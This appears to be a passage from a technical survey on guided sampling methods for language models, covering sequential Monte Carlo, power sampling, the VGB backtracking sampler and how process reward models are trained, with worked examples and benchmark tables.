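In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a response is a string of H symbols, and the base model picks each symbol from a, b and c with equal probability. A response is good if it contains no c. The value of a partial response is (2/3)^(symbols remaining) if it has no c so far, and zero otherwise. Guided sampling therefore gives a and b equal weight and never picks c. If the developer draws symbols from the base model and rejects every c, each step takes 1.5 draws on average.

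| Length H | Complete responses needed without a guide | Single symbols needed with a guide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 15 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 30 |
| 50 | 638 million | 75 |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 150 |

The saving is this large because the difficulty is spread evenly over the response. Suppose instead that every valid proof of the lemma starts with the same unusual opening paragraph, which the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts, and that the rest is easy. The first step then has a ratio of 10,000 by itself, so the developer would have to draw about 10,000 openings. A guide that recognised the right one would still save the developer from finishing the other proofs.

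A larger obstacle is that V is usually intractable to compute exactly, so developers use an approximate guide. This may be a process reward model (a network trained to score partial responses), another language model acting as a judge, or the base model's own probabilities.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

An approximate guide can lead a single response astray, so many methods develop several partial responses, or particles, at once. Sequential Monte Carlo resembles splitting, but it replaces the pass-or-fail levels with weights:

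1. Start N empty particles.
2. Extend each one by a step, such as a token or a paragraph, drawn from the base model.
3. Weight each particle by the guide's score after the step divided by its score before the step.
4. Resample by drawing N particles from the current ones, with repetition, in proportion to their weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete, using the true reward in place of the guide's score for the last weight. Return one particle, chosen in proportion to its weight.

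Suppose the guide scores four partial proofs at 2% each, and after another line of text the scores are 0%, 2%, 2% and 4%. The weights are 0, 1, 1 and 2. On average, resampling drops the first proof and keeps one copy each of the second and third and two copies of the fourth.

If the developer extends the particles with a model other than the base model, each weight must also be multiplied by the base model's probability of the extension divided by the other model's, as in importance sampling. Many implementations resample only when the weights have become uneven. They measure the unevenness by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example it is 16/6, so the four particles are equivalent to about 2.7 equally weighted ones.

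Multiplying the guide's initial score by the average weight from each step also gives an estimate of p. This estimate is correct on average even if the guide is inaccurate, as long as the guide never gives a score of zero to a partial response that could still succeed.

Lew and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2023, using it to enforce rules such as the limit on word length, fill gaps in a text, and write continuations that were likely under several prompts at once. Copied particles share their opening text, so the program stored the model's calculations for that text and reused them. The weights in these tasks came from rules or probabilities that a program could evaluate as the text grew.

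A proof checker gives no such intermediate information. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks, called twist functions, to estimate how each partial response would turn out. They show that the best possible twist is proportional to the expected final reward, the value function V. A twist can also help choose tokens. Drawing the next token in proportion to base probability times twist makes the next weights vary as little as possible.

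Because the last weight uses the true reward, as N grows the method approaches the same distribution even with a poor twist, but it needs more particles to get close. Zhao and colleagues used the method to write reviews with a chosen sentiment, fill gaps in text, and find undesirable outputs from a pre-trained model. Developers can use these outputs to test a model or train it to be harmless.

### How the number of particles grows with length

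Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that with N particles the error of sequential Monte Carlo is at most

√(H² × C_act × (C_χ + 1) / N).

The error is the total variation distance between the method's output distribution and the target, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses. H is the number of steps, and C_act is an upper limit on the per-step ratio V(x + t)/V(x). C_χ measures the guide's inaccuracy and is zero for a perfect guide. At each length, the guide defines a distribution over partial responses proportional to base probability times score, and C_χ is an upper limit on the chi-squared divergence between the target and that distribution.

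The proof tracks the running estimate of p. Each of the H steps adds a random error, relative to p, of at most about √(C_act × (C_χ + 1)/N), and summing these errors gives the bound.

With 20 steps, a per-step limit of 10 and a perfect guide, an error of 0.1 requires

N = 20² × 10 / 0.1² = 400,000 particles.

The bound is useful for showing how the number of particles grows, but not for choosing how many to use in practice, since experiments typically use between 16 and 128. Doubling the length or halving the error quadruples the number of particles. If the per-step ratio is 2, the bound gives 80,000 particles for 20 steps and 2 million for 100. Rejection sampling of whole responses could need about a million draws for 20 steps and 10³⁰ for 100.

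Sequential Monte Carlo needs many particles even with a perfect guide, because it uses the guide only to choose among steps the base model has already drawn. With a single particle there is nothing to choose from, so the output is an ordinary base-model response. Token-by-token sampling with the same guide, by contrast, is exact with one. Golowich and colleagues also describe a version of sequential Monte Carlo that accepts or rejects each proposed step according to the guide's score. With a perfect guide, this version is exact for any number of particles.

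### Experiments with guided generation

To test the theorem, Golowich and colleagues needed a task with a known value function. They had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, generate responses to one prompt and used its distribution of responses to another prompt as the target. The exact value of a partial response is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. In one test, they kept the guide exact and varied the distance between the prompts. In another, they kept the prompts fixed and made the guide less accurate. With 32 particles, the sampling error rose with the distance between the prompts and with the guide's inaccuracy, as the theorem predicts.

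The researchers then ran best-of-32 and sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles a hundred times each on every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters guided a much smaller Qwen2.5 model, and both methods returned the finished response with the highest guide score. Sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, and the results on two years of AIME problems were similar. The two methods produced the same number of responses, but their computation differed because sequential Monte Carlo also has to run the guide on partial responses.

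The theorem explained these results less well. On ten of the problems, the researchers varied how extreme the guide's scores were and estimated how far each version was from the true value function. Less accurate scores often led to higher accuracy on the problems. Golowich and colleagues suspect that extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also remove some kinds of correct solution. Losing those kinds is a large error if the aim is to reproduce every kind of correct solution in the right proportion, but it does little harm if only one correct answer is needed.

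A developer can also estimate the value of a partial response by letting the base model continue it. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, do this without training a new guide. Their method extends 16 partial responses, called particles, in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics and science, and weights them with unit tests or an existing process reward model. After resampling, it proposes a new final block for each copy with a low reward. It then generates two short continuations of each version, old and new, and uses them to decide which to keep.

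The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved with one final answer.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Best-of-N | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with rewards | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| The same, with lookahead | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
| GRPO training on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

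The comparison with best-of-N on code favours the guided methods. They could run unit tests while writing a program, whereas best-of-N, in the test of different budgets, chose the program with the highest probability under the model. If best-of-N had run the same tests, it could have returned any sampled program that passed. Comparing the two guided methods is fairer because they used the same rewards. In that comparison, lookahead added 8.0 points on MATH500 and 9.1 on HumanEval.

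Lookahead uses extra tokens, but the simpler method did not match it even when given more tokens. On 82 of the HumanEval problems, the simpler method stopped improving at about 73% after 16 particles, while the version with lookahead reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. Lookahead's advantage over GRPO is less consistent. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model specialised in mathematics, lookahead scored 78.2% on MATH500 and GRPO scored 78.5%.

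Two continuations are informative only if they receive different rewards. If the reward came only from a proof checker for the lemma, both would nearly always fail, which is the problem VinePPO had on the large graphs.

### Sharpening the base model without a reward

The base model's own probabilities can serve as the score when no reward is available. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose sampling from the power distribution,

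target(y) = base(y)^α / Z, with α above 1,

which makes likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer. It is the tilted distribution for a reward of log base(y) and β = 1/(α − 1). As α grows, it concentrates on the single most likely response.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so separately for each token. Suppose a model opens with A 40% of the time and always continues the same way. The other 60% of the time it opens with B and chooses equally among three continuations, so each complete response that begins with B has probability 20%. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the A response a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the three B responses a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A comes first 57% of the time. The corresponding temperature, 1/2, squares the probabilities of the openings themselves, giving weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so A comes first only 31%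 of the time. The results differ because the power distribution weights complete responses, and each response that begins with B is less likely than the one that begins with A.

Nobody can compute Z for long responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose probabilities are known only up to a constant:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
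2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the new version with probability min{1, [base(new)^α × q(old)] / [base(old)^α × q(new)]}, where q is the probability of proposing that version. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then go on to the next block.

With enough repetitions, the results follow the power distribution. Karan and Du used α = 4 and ten repetitions per block, which took about 8.8 times as many tokens as generating a response once.

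| Model and benchmark | One draw | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

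Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen models and beat it on code, although the GRPO training used only mathematics. Most of the improvement over a single sample came from low temperature, which requires no extra compute. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained.

Later work reduced the computation the method needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) adjusts the probabilities during ordinary token-by-token generation, which reduces the delay more than tenfold. Its accuracy on MATH500 was about the same, at 70.8% for Qwen2.5-7B in the comparison by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) instead trains the model towards the power distribution. The trained model gained 11.6 points with a single response, compared with 12.4 points for the untrained model when choosing among sixteen candidates.

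### Whether the power distribution explains the gains

In *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026), He, Guo and colleagues compared several samplers on MATH500. Best-of-N is much simpler than the other methods, but with the model's own probability as the score, it beat the Metropolis–Hastings method and matched sequential Monte Carlo. The particles from sequential Monte Carlo had mostly become alike, so taking more than one of its answers helped little. Replica exchange, which runs linked searches at different response lengths and swaps text between them, was less accurate on the first answer but found more correct answers in 15 attempts.

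Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution. When they ran Power-SMC, which applies sequential Monte Carlo to this target, with 64 particles, the effective sample size fell to about eight within 64 tokens of each resampling, and the final responses began with only six distinct openings. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler behaved much like a search that accepts a rewrite whenever it is more probable.

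They then tried a cruder method. They generated 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. For comparison, they trained models to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do, using log-probability as the reward. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with α = 4.

| Model | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Keep the most probable | Trained towards the target |
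|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 70.6% | 70.0% | training failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.7% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 43.6% |

The cruder rule reproduced nearly all of Power-SMC's gains. Matching the target more closely helped the Instruct model, whose GPQA score also rose from 35.1% to 41.0%. On Phi-3.5-mini, however, closer matching did worse than the samplers. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from selecting probable responses, and that matching the power distribution more closely helps only when the model already suits the task.

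### When the likelier responses are the better ones

A simple calculation shows why the starting model matters so much. Suppose every good response has the same probability g and every bad one has the same probability b. Raising all the probabilities to the power α multiplies the odds of a good response by

(g/b)^(α − 1).

For the lemma, the odds of a valid proof start at about one in 10,000. If each valid proof is ten times as likely as each invalid one, α = 4 multiplies the odds by 1,000, and 9% of the target's responses are valid. If valid and invalid proofs are equally likely individually, the odds stay the same. If each valid proof is a tenth as likely as each invalid one, only one response in 10 million is valid. Sharpening therefore helps when each good response is more likely than each bad one, even if good responses are rarer in total.

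Real responses vary far more in probability than this, and the sampler also has to find the good ones. Even if valid proofs make up 9% of the target, choosing the most probable of 16 base-model draws returns one at most 0.16% of the time, because the N-fold ceiling limits the rate to 16 times the base model's.

The published successes come from tasks that the base model already often got right. The models in Karan and Du's tests solved 40% to 50% of MATH500 with one ordinary draw. Power sampling had a higher pass@k than the base model at small k, but the two converged as k grew, so it mostly found solutions that repeated ordinary sampling would also have found with more draws. On GPQA, where random guessing scores 25%, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 27.8% to 31.8%.

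Milder sharpening may help a model find rarer solutions. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the power distribution with α = 1.5, its pass@k on MATH500 at large k rose above the original model's, but stronger sharpening lowered it.

A response can also have a high probability for reasons unrelated to quality, most commonly because it is short. Lew and colleagues found that the one-word continuation "no" was more likely after "The Fed says" than any particular long one, although its probability was only about one in 125,000. The same bias caused the training run on Qwen2.5-7B to fail by collapsing into very short answers. The samplers avoided this collapse because they never got close enough to the power distribution for its bias towards short answers to dominate.

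## Errors in the guide and the cost of training it

With an exact guide, a developer can generate a valid proof token by token without backtracking. Learned guides are only approximate, and guided sampling uses them at every token, so small errors can accumulate over a long response.

### How small errors accumulate

Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the earlier example of strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, where a string is good if it contains no *c*. An exact guide gives *a* and *b* equal weight. Suppose a learned guide is exact except that it overrates every partial string ending in *a* by a fraction ε, here 10%. Guided sampling then picks *a* 52.4% of the time (1.1/2.1) instead of half the time.

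A string of H symbols from the target contains H/2 a's on average, with a standard deviation of √H/2. The biased guide raises this average by about εH/4, or ε√H/2 standard deviations. The total variation error in the output distribution therefore grows roughly in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum of 100%.

| Length H | Error at ε = 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 400 | 37% |
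| 1,600 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

None of the guide's scores is off by more than 10%, but at 10,000 symbols the output distribution barely overlaps with the target distribution. Every output string is still good, so these errors don't matter to a developer who needs only one good string.

The errors build up because the guide's scores are inconsistent with each other. Under an exact guide, the value of a partial response equals the average value of its one-token extensions, so the intermediate values cancel along the response. The biased guide breaks this rule and leaves a small uncancelled factor at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not accumulate if the guide is the exact value function for some slightly different reward. A network trained to predict values directly is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

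A guide that lags by one step reduces the reward. Suppose each symbol is 0 or 1, the base model picks them equally often, and the reward is the share of 1s. Rohatgi and colleagues set β to 1/H, at which the target picks 1 about 73% of the time. Their guide gives each partial response the value it had before its last symbol, and no score is off by more than a factor of two. But adding a 0 then leads to the same score as adding a 1, so the guide has no effect and the output is half 1s, like the base model's.

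The lagging guide is still informative, because its score shows one symbol later whether the previous choice was good, but a sampler that never deletes symbols cannot use this information. Similarly, a mistake in one line of a proof can become obvious only in the next line.

### A sampler that deletes

Rohatgi and colleagues designed an algorithm, VGB, that can go back. It treats all partial responses as a tree. The empty response is the root, each branch adds a token, and the finished responses are the leaves. VGB takes a random walk on this tree:

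1. Start with the empty response.
2. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its base probability times the guide's score for the extended text. Give deletion of the last token a weight equal to the guide's score for the current text.
3. With probability one half, stay put. Otherwise, pick a move in proportion to the weights.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of moves. If the walk ends on an unfinished response, run it again.

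With an exact guide, the weights of all the extensions add up to the weight of deletion, so the walk goes forwards and backwards equally often. With the lagging guide, when the walk moves from an unfinished string, it deletes the last symbol 65% of the time if that symbol is 0 but only 41% of the time if it is 1, so the late scores correct earlier choices.

The distribution over finished responses is right even if the scores for partial responses are wrong. To see why, give the branch between a text x and its extension x + t the weight

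base(x + t) × score(x + t).

At each text, the walk chooses which adjoining branch to follow, extending or deleting, in proportion to these weights. Such a walk spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of the branches that meet there. A finished response y has only one branch, with weight base(y) × score(y). If the score of a finished response is its true reward, the walk visits finished responses in proportion to base(y) × reward(y), which is the target. Errors in the scores of partial responses affect how long the walk spends on unfinished text and how quickly it reaches these proportions, but not the proportions themselves.

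The guarantee requires the true reward for finished responses and a guide whose score for every partial response is within a factor of 1 + ε of its value. For a response of H steps, the walk then needs on the order of H² × (1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. The H² factor is natural for a walk that goes forwards and backwards about equally often. Because the walk may end on unfinished text, it may have to be repeated, which brings the total to about H³ moves. A variant that stays longer at finished responses reduces this to about H². For 100 steps, H³ is a million, far fewer than the 10³⁰ draws of whole responses in the earlier example of two-way choices.

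Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse guides that are accurate only on average over responses drawn from the target. The bound on the number of moves then rises to the order of H⁵, and VGB's output is no longer guaranteed to match the target closely. But for most of the target's responses, VGB's probability is still lower than the target's by at most a factor proportional to H. Best-of-N applied to VGB's outputs, with N also proportional to H, can therefore recover nearly all of the target's success rate.

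### How backtracking performed

The researchers' main test used a small transformer trained to write balanced strings of brackets. Four-fifths of the brackets in its training data were square, so the model struggled after an opening that contained only round ones. The researchers trained a guide on 10,000 of the model's completions of one such opening, then drew 3,000 completions with each method. None of the methods could check the finished string. A step is one added or deleted symbol. Block best-of-N repeatedly draws several candidates for the next block and keeps the one with the highest score.

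| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Guided sampling without deletion | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 candidates for each symbol | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. VGB's outputs were highly accurate and varied, while block best-of-N was slightly more accurate but kept returning the same few strings.

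A developer who can check finished strings can repeat guided sampling without deletion until one passes. This takes about 29 steps on average (17/0.58), far fewer than VGB takes for a single string. Backtracking is therefore most useful when nobody can check the finished response, when variety matters, or when errors accumulate so badly that sampling without deletion almost never succeeds.

The researchers compared VGB with repeated sampling from the base model on 12 openings that the base model completed correctly 1% to 10% of the time. VGB took more steps per correct string than repeated sampling on the easiest opening (315 versus 276), but fewer on the hardest (441 versus 981). On all 12 openings, VGB also reproduced the positions of the opening brackets more accurately than guided sampling without deletion.

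In another test, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a short Python function. Both guided methods could check the result, so they were compared on how closely their valid test cases matched the base model's. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was about a quarter lower than that of guided sampling without deletion. The two methods showed no clear difference in the types of object in the test cases or in how many of the test cases were distinct. When neither method could check the result, VGB was still more accurate if the guide's input was the whole partial response, but not if it was only the model's internal state at the last token.

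The last test needed no trained guide. The same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed in 6 of 10,000 ordinary draws. The guide's score was zero for any text containing an "e" and otherwise depended only on the number of tokens left. Without deletion, this amounts to banning every token that contains an "e", and one result was a sentence about buying "two hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred VGB's text for coherence more often than the text generated without deletion. VGB could delete the start of a word that had no natural ending without an "e".

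### A limit on methods that never look ahead

VGB has to make its moves one after another. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many partial responses in parallel and needs only H rounds, but it discards some of them before later scores can show that they were promising.

Golowich and colleagues prove that this has a cost for any "myopic" particle method, meaning one that chooses which particles to keep at each step without using scores from later steps. They assume that no per-step ratio exceeds 2 and that every score is within a factor of e³, or about 20, of the true value. No myopic method with at most

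log H / (4 log log H)

particles can then be reliable for all long responses. There are problems on which some set of responses has at least half of the target's probability, but the method produces it with probability below H^(−1/5).

A rough calculation suggests why more steps require more particles. If a misleading score at one step ruins each of N particles independently with probability one half, it ruins all of them with probability 2^(−N). Over H such steps, losing all the particles at once becomes likely when H exceeds about 2^N, so N has to grow with the logarithm of H.

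The bound is below two particles even for a billion steps, so it gives no guidance on how many to use. It does show that no fixed number of particles is enough at every length. The best guarantee that Golowich and colleagues give for a guide of this accuracy needs a number of particles roughly proportional to H, and the true requirement is unknown. Looking ahead might avoid the bound. VGB in effect looks ahead, since whether it deletes a token depends on the scores of possible continuations.

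### Learning a guide from rare successes

All of these methods start with a guide that is at least roughly right. Researchers usually train one by drawing finished responses from the base model, cutting them off at various points, and fitting a network to predict the final reward from the partial text. This works if the base model succeeds often enough. In the bracket test, the base model succeeded 2.8% of the time, so the 10,000 training completions contained about 280 correct strings.

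If p is one in a million, 100,000 responses have about a 10% chance of containing a success. If none succeeds, every training label is zero, and the best fit is a guide that scores everything zero. Getting a success with 95% probability takes about 3 million draws, and a developer who gets one already has the response the guide was supposed to help find. For a single response to a single prompt, training a guide this way therefore takes at least as much computation as plain sampling. It can save computation if the guide also works on other prompts, or if the developer wants many good responses to the same one.

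Drawing several continuations from each partial response does not solve the problem, because nearly all of them fail whether the opening was good or bad, as VinePPO's did on the large graphs. *ReARTeR* (2025) reports that its training method often gave a value of zero to every step on difficult questions, so the guide could not learn from those questions which steps were wrong.

A guide can also be useless despite a low average error. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a problem in which responses are strings of H binary digits, and the target puts just over half of its probability on one string, which consists of H/2 zeros followed by a secret code. Their guide is exact for the first half and contains no information about the code. For H = 40, its average relative error over the base model's responses is about one in a million, because the base model almost never starts with 20 zeros. But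 a sampler that relies on the guide alone can find the code only by luck. The guide has to be accurate on the partial responses that are likely under the target, and the base model rarely produces those. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training can achieve this accuracy.

Even on problems that a model sometimes solves, the correctness of the final answer is a noisy label for a partial response. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) kept the first 90% of the reasoning in correct solutions and had the model write the rest again. The average success rate was as low as 74% for short solutions to hard problems. Many incorrect solutions contained reasoning from which the model could still reach the right answer.

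### Labels for individual steps

People or a stronger model can label steps without waiting for the base model to succeed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares guides trained on three kinds of label. The first kind came from continuing the solution from each step several times and checking the final answers, the second from a larger language model acting as a judge, and the third from people. Each guide was tested on finding the first wrong step in a solution or recognising that there was none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

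| Test problems | Continuations (860,000 examples) | Model as judge (860,000) | People (264,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |

Labels from continuations worked best on the easiest problems and worst on the two hardest sets. On Omni-MATH, the guide trained on them recognised only 54% of correct solutions as correct, compared with 86% for human labels. This would be expected if many sound steps on hard problems had been labelled bad because the model could not finish from there. The comparison with the judge's labels is more controlled, because those were given to the same solutions as the continuation labels, while the human labels came from a separate collection.

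The guides that were better at finding errors were slightly worse at choosing answers. When picking one of eight solutions, guides trained on continuations averaged 65.9%, those trained on the judge's labels 65.3%, and those trained on human labels 64.9%. All three scored below the 66.2% achieved by taking the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to strict guides penalising solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

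Human labels and labels from continuations also measure different things. *SCAN* (2025) points out that continuations show whether a particular model can reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. *SCAN* treats this as a source of noise, but guided sampling needs to know that chance of success. A person who marks a line of a proof as correct hasn't said whether it helps complete the proof, so human labels can steer a model away from mistakes without showing it which correct line to pursue.

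Human labelling is also expensive, and *StepWiser* (2025) describes it as generally infeasible for larger and harder problem sets. Labelling may be more practical for rare honest answers, because a reader can often spot flattery in the first sentence. For an unproved lemma, even an expert may be unable to tell whether the opening of a proof is promising.

### Checkers and easier problems

A formal proof checker can reject an invalid step as soon as the model writes it, and it needs no training or earlier successful proof to do so. If a proof is rare only because small errors add up over many steps, checking each step removes almost all of the difficulty, as in the earlier 200-step example. But if the proof is rare because it depends on an unusual idea, the checker will keep accepting steps that are valid but useless.

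Partial checks on code can take little time. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran a program analyser seven times while a model generated each program. Diffusion models refine a whole text over many rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The checks added 2% to 6% to the generation time and multiplied the number of successful programs per unit of time by 2.79 on one benchmark and 1.58 on another.

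In the same work, the researchers also trained a guide once, for 1.8 hours of GPU time, on programming problems that did not appear in the tests. On two other benchmarks, its predictions of whether programs would run correctly had rank correlations of about 0.84 with the actual results. A version without this training had correlations of about 0.1 or less, and using it made accuracy 5 to 9 percentage points lower than using no guide.

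The most direct way around the shortage of successes is to train the guide on easier problems, where the base model can supply plenty of them, and apply it to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a guide on the three easiest of the five levels of MATH and used its scores as rewards on problems from all five. In one comparison, accuracy on the easier levels rose from 28.2% to 45.4%, but on the two hardest it rose only from 12.2% to 14.9%. Reinforcement learning on easy problems with an answer key had already reached 14.1% on the two hardest levels, so most of the small gain there did not depend on the guide's scores for hard problems.

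Scoring finished programs transferred better to harder problems. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and used it to choose among 16 programs from a model with 34 billion parameters. Compared with generating a single program, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7% and the share of competition problems solved from zero to 3%.

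These hard problems were far more common than one in a million. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training models on easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard data, but that this share may start to fall when the difficulty gap is large enough. A guide that recognises good steps in familiar proofs may miss the one unfamiliar step that a new lemma needs.

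### Training one level at a time

When the model reaches the final goal too rarely to train a guide, the developer can use successes at intermediate goals. In the earlier task with six checkpoints, a thousand attempts at the first one give about 100 successes, enough to start training a guide for that stage. The developer can then begin the next thousand attempts from partial responses that passed, and repeat this up to the last checkpoint. The later examples also come from the partial responses the guide needs to be accurate on.

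The developer can alternate between improving the guide and searching with it. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training the generator and the guide in turn on selected search results can make the guide's estimates more accurate, although drawing many continuations still takes a lot of compute. The cycle also can't start without some successes.

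Partial credit can help train a guide when full successes are too rare to learn from. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) trained a guide for a system that recommends a product by writing its code one symbol at a time. Exact matches were too rare, so it gave partial credit for products similar to the right one. It also used temporal-difference learning, which fits the guide's score for each partial code to the reward for the next symbol plus the guide's score once that symbol is added. This passes information about rewards from later steps back to earlier ones, but it doesn't help if every reward is zero. Similarity is also much easier to define between products than between a failed proof and a valid one.

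Hints can also make success common at first, much like the solution openings that Qu and colleagues supplied. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model that fails to solve a problem unaided receives hints and revises its answers, and the hints become weaker as it improves. This method trains the model that writes the responses, not a separate guide, but the successful revisions could be used to train either. Hints, like the openings, require someone to know part of the solution already.
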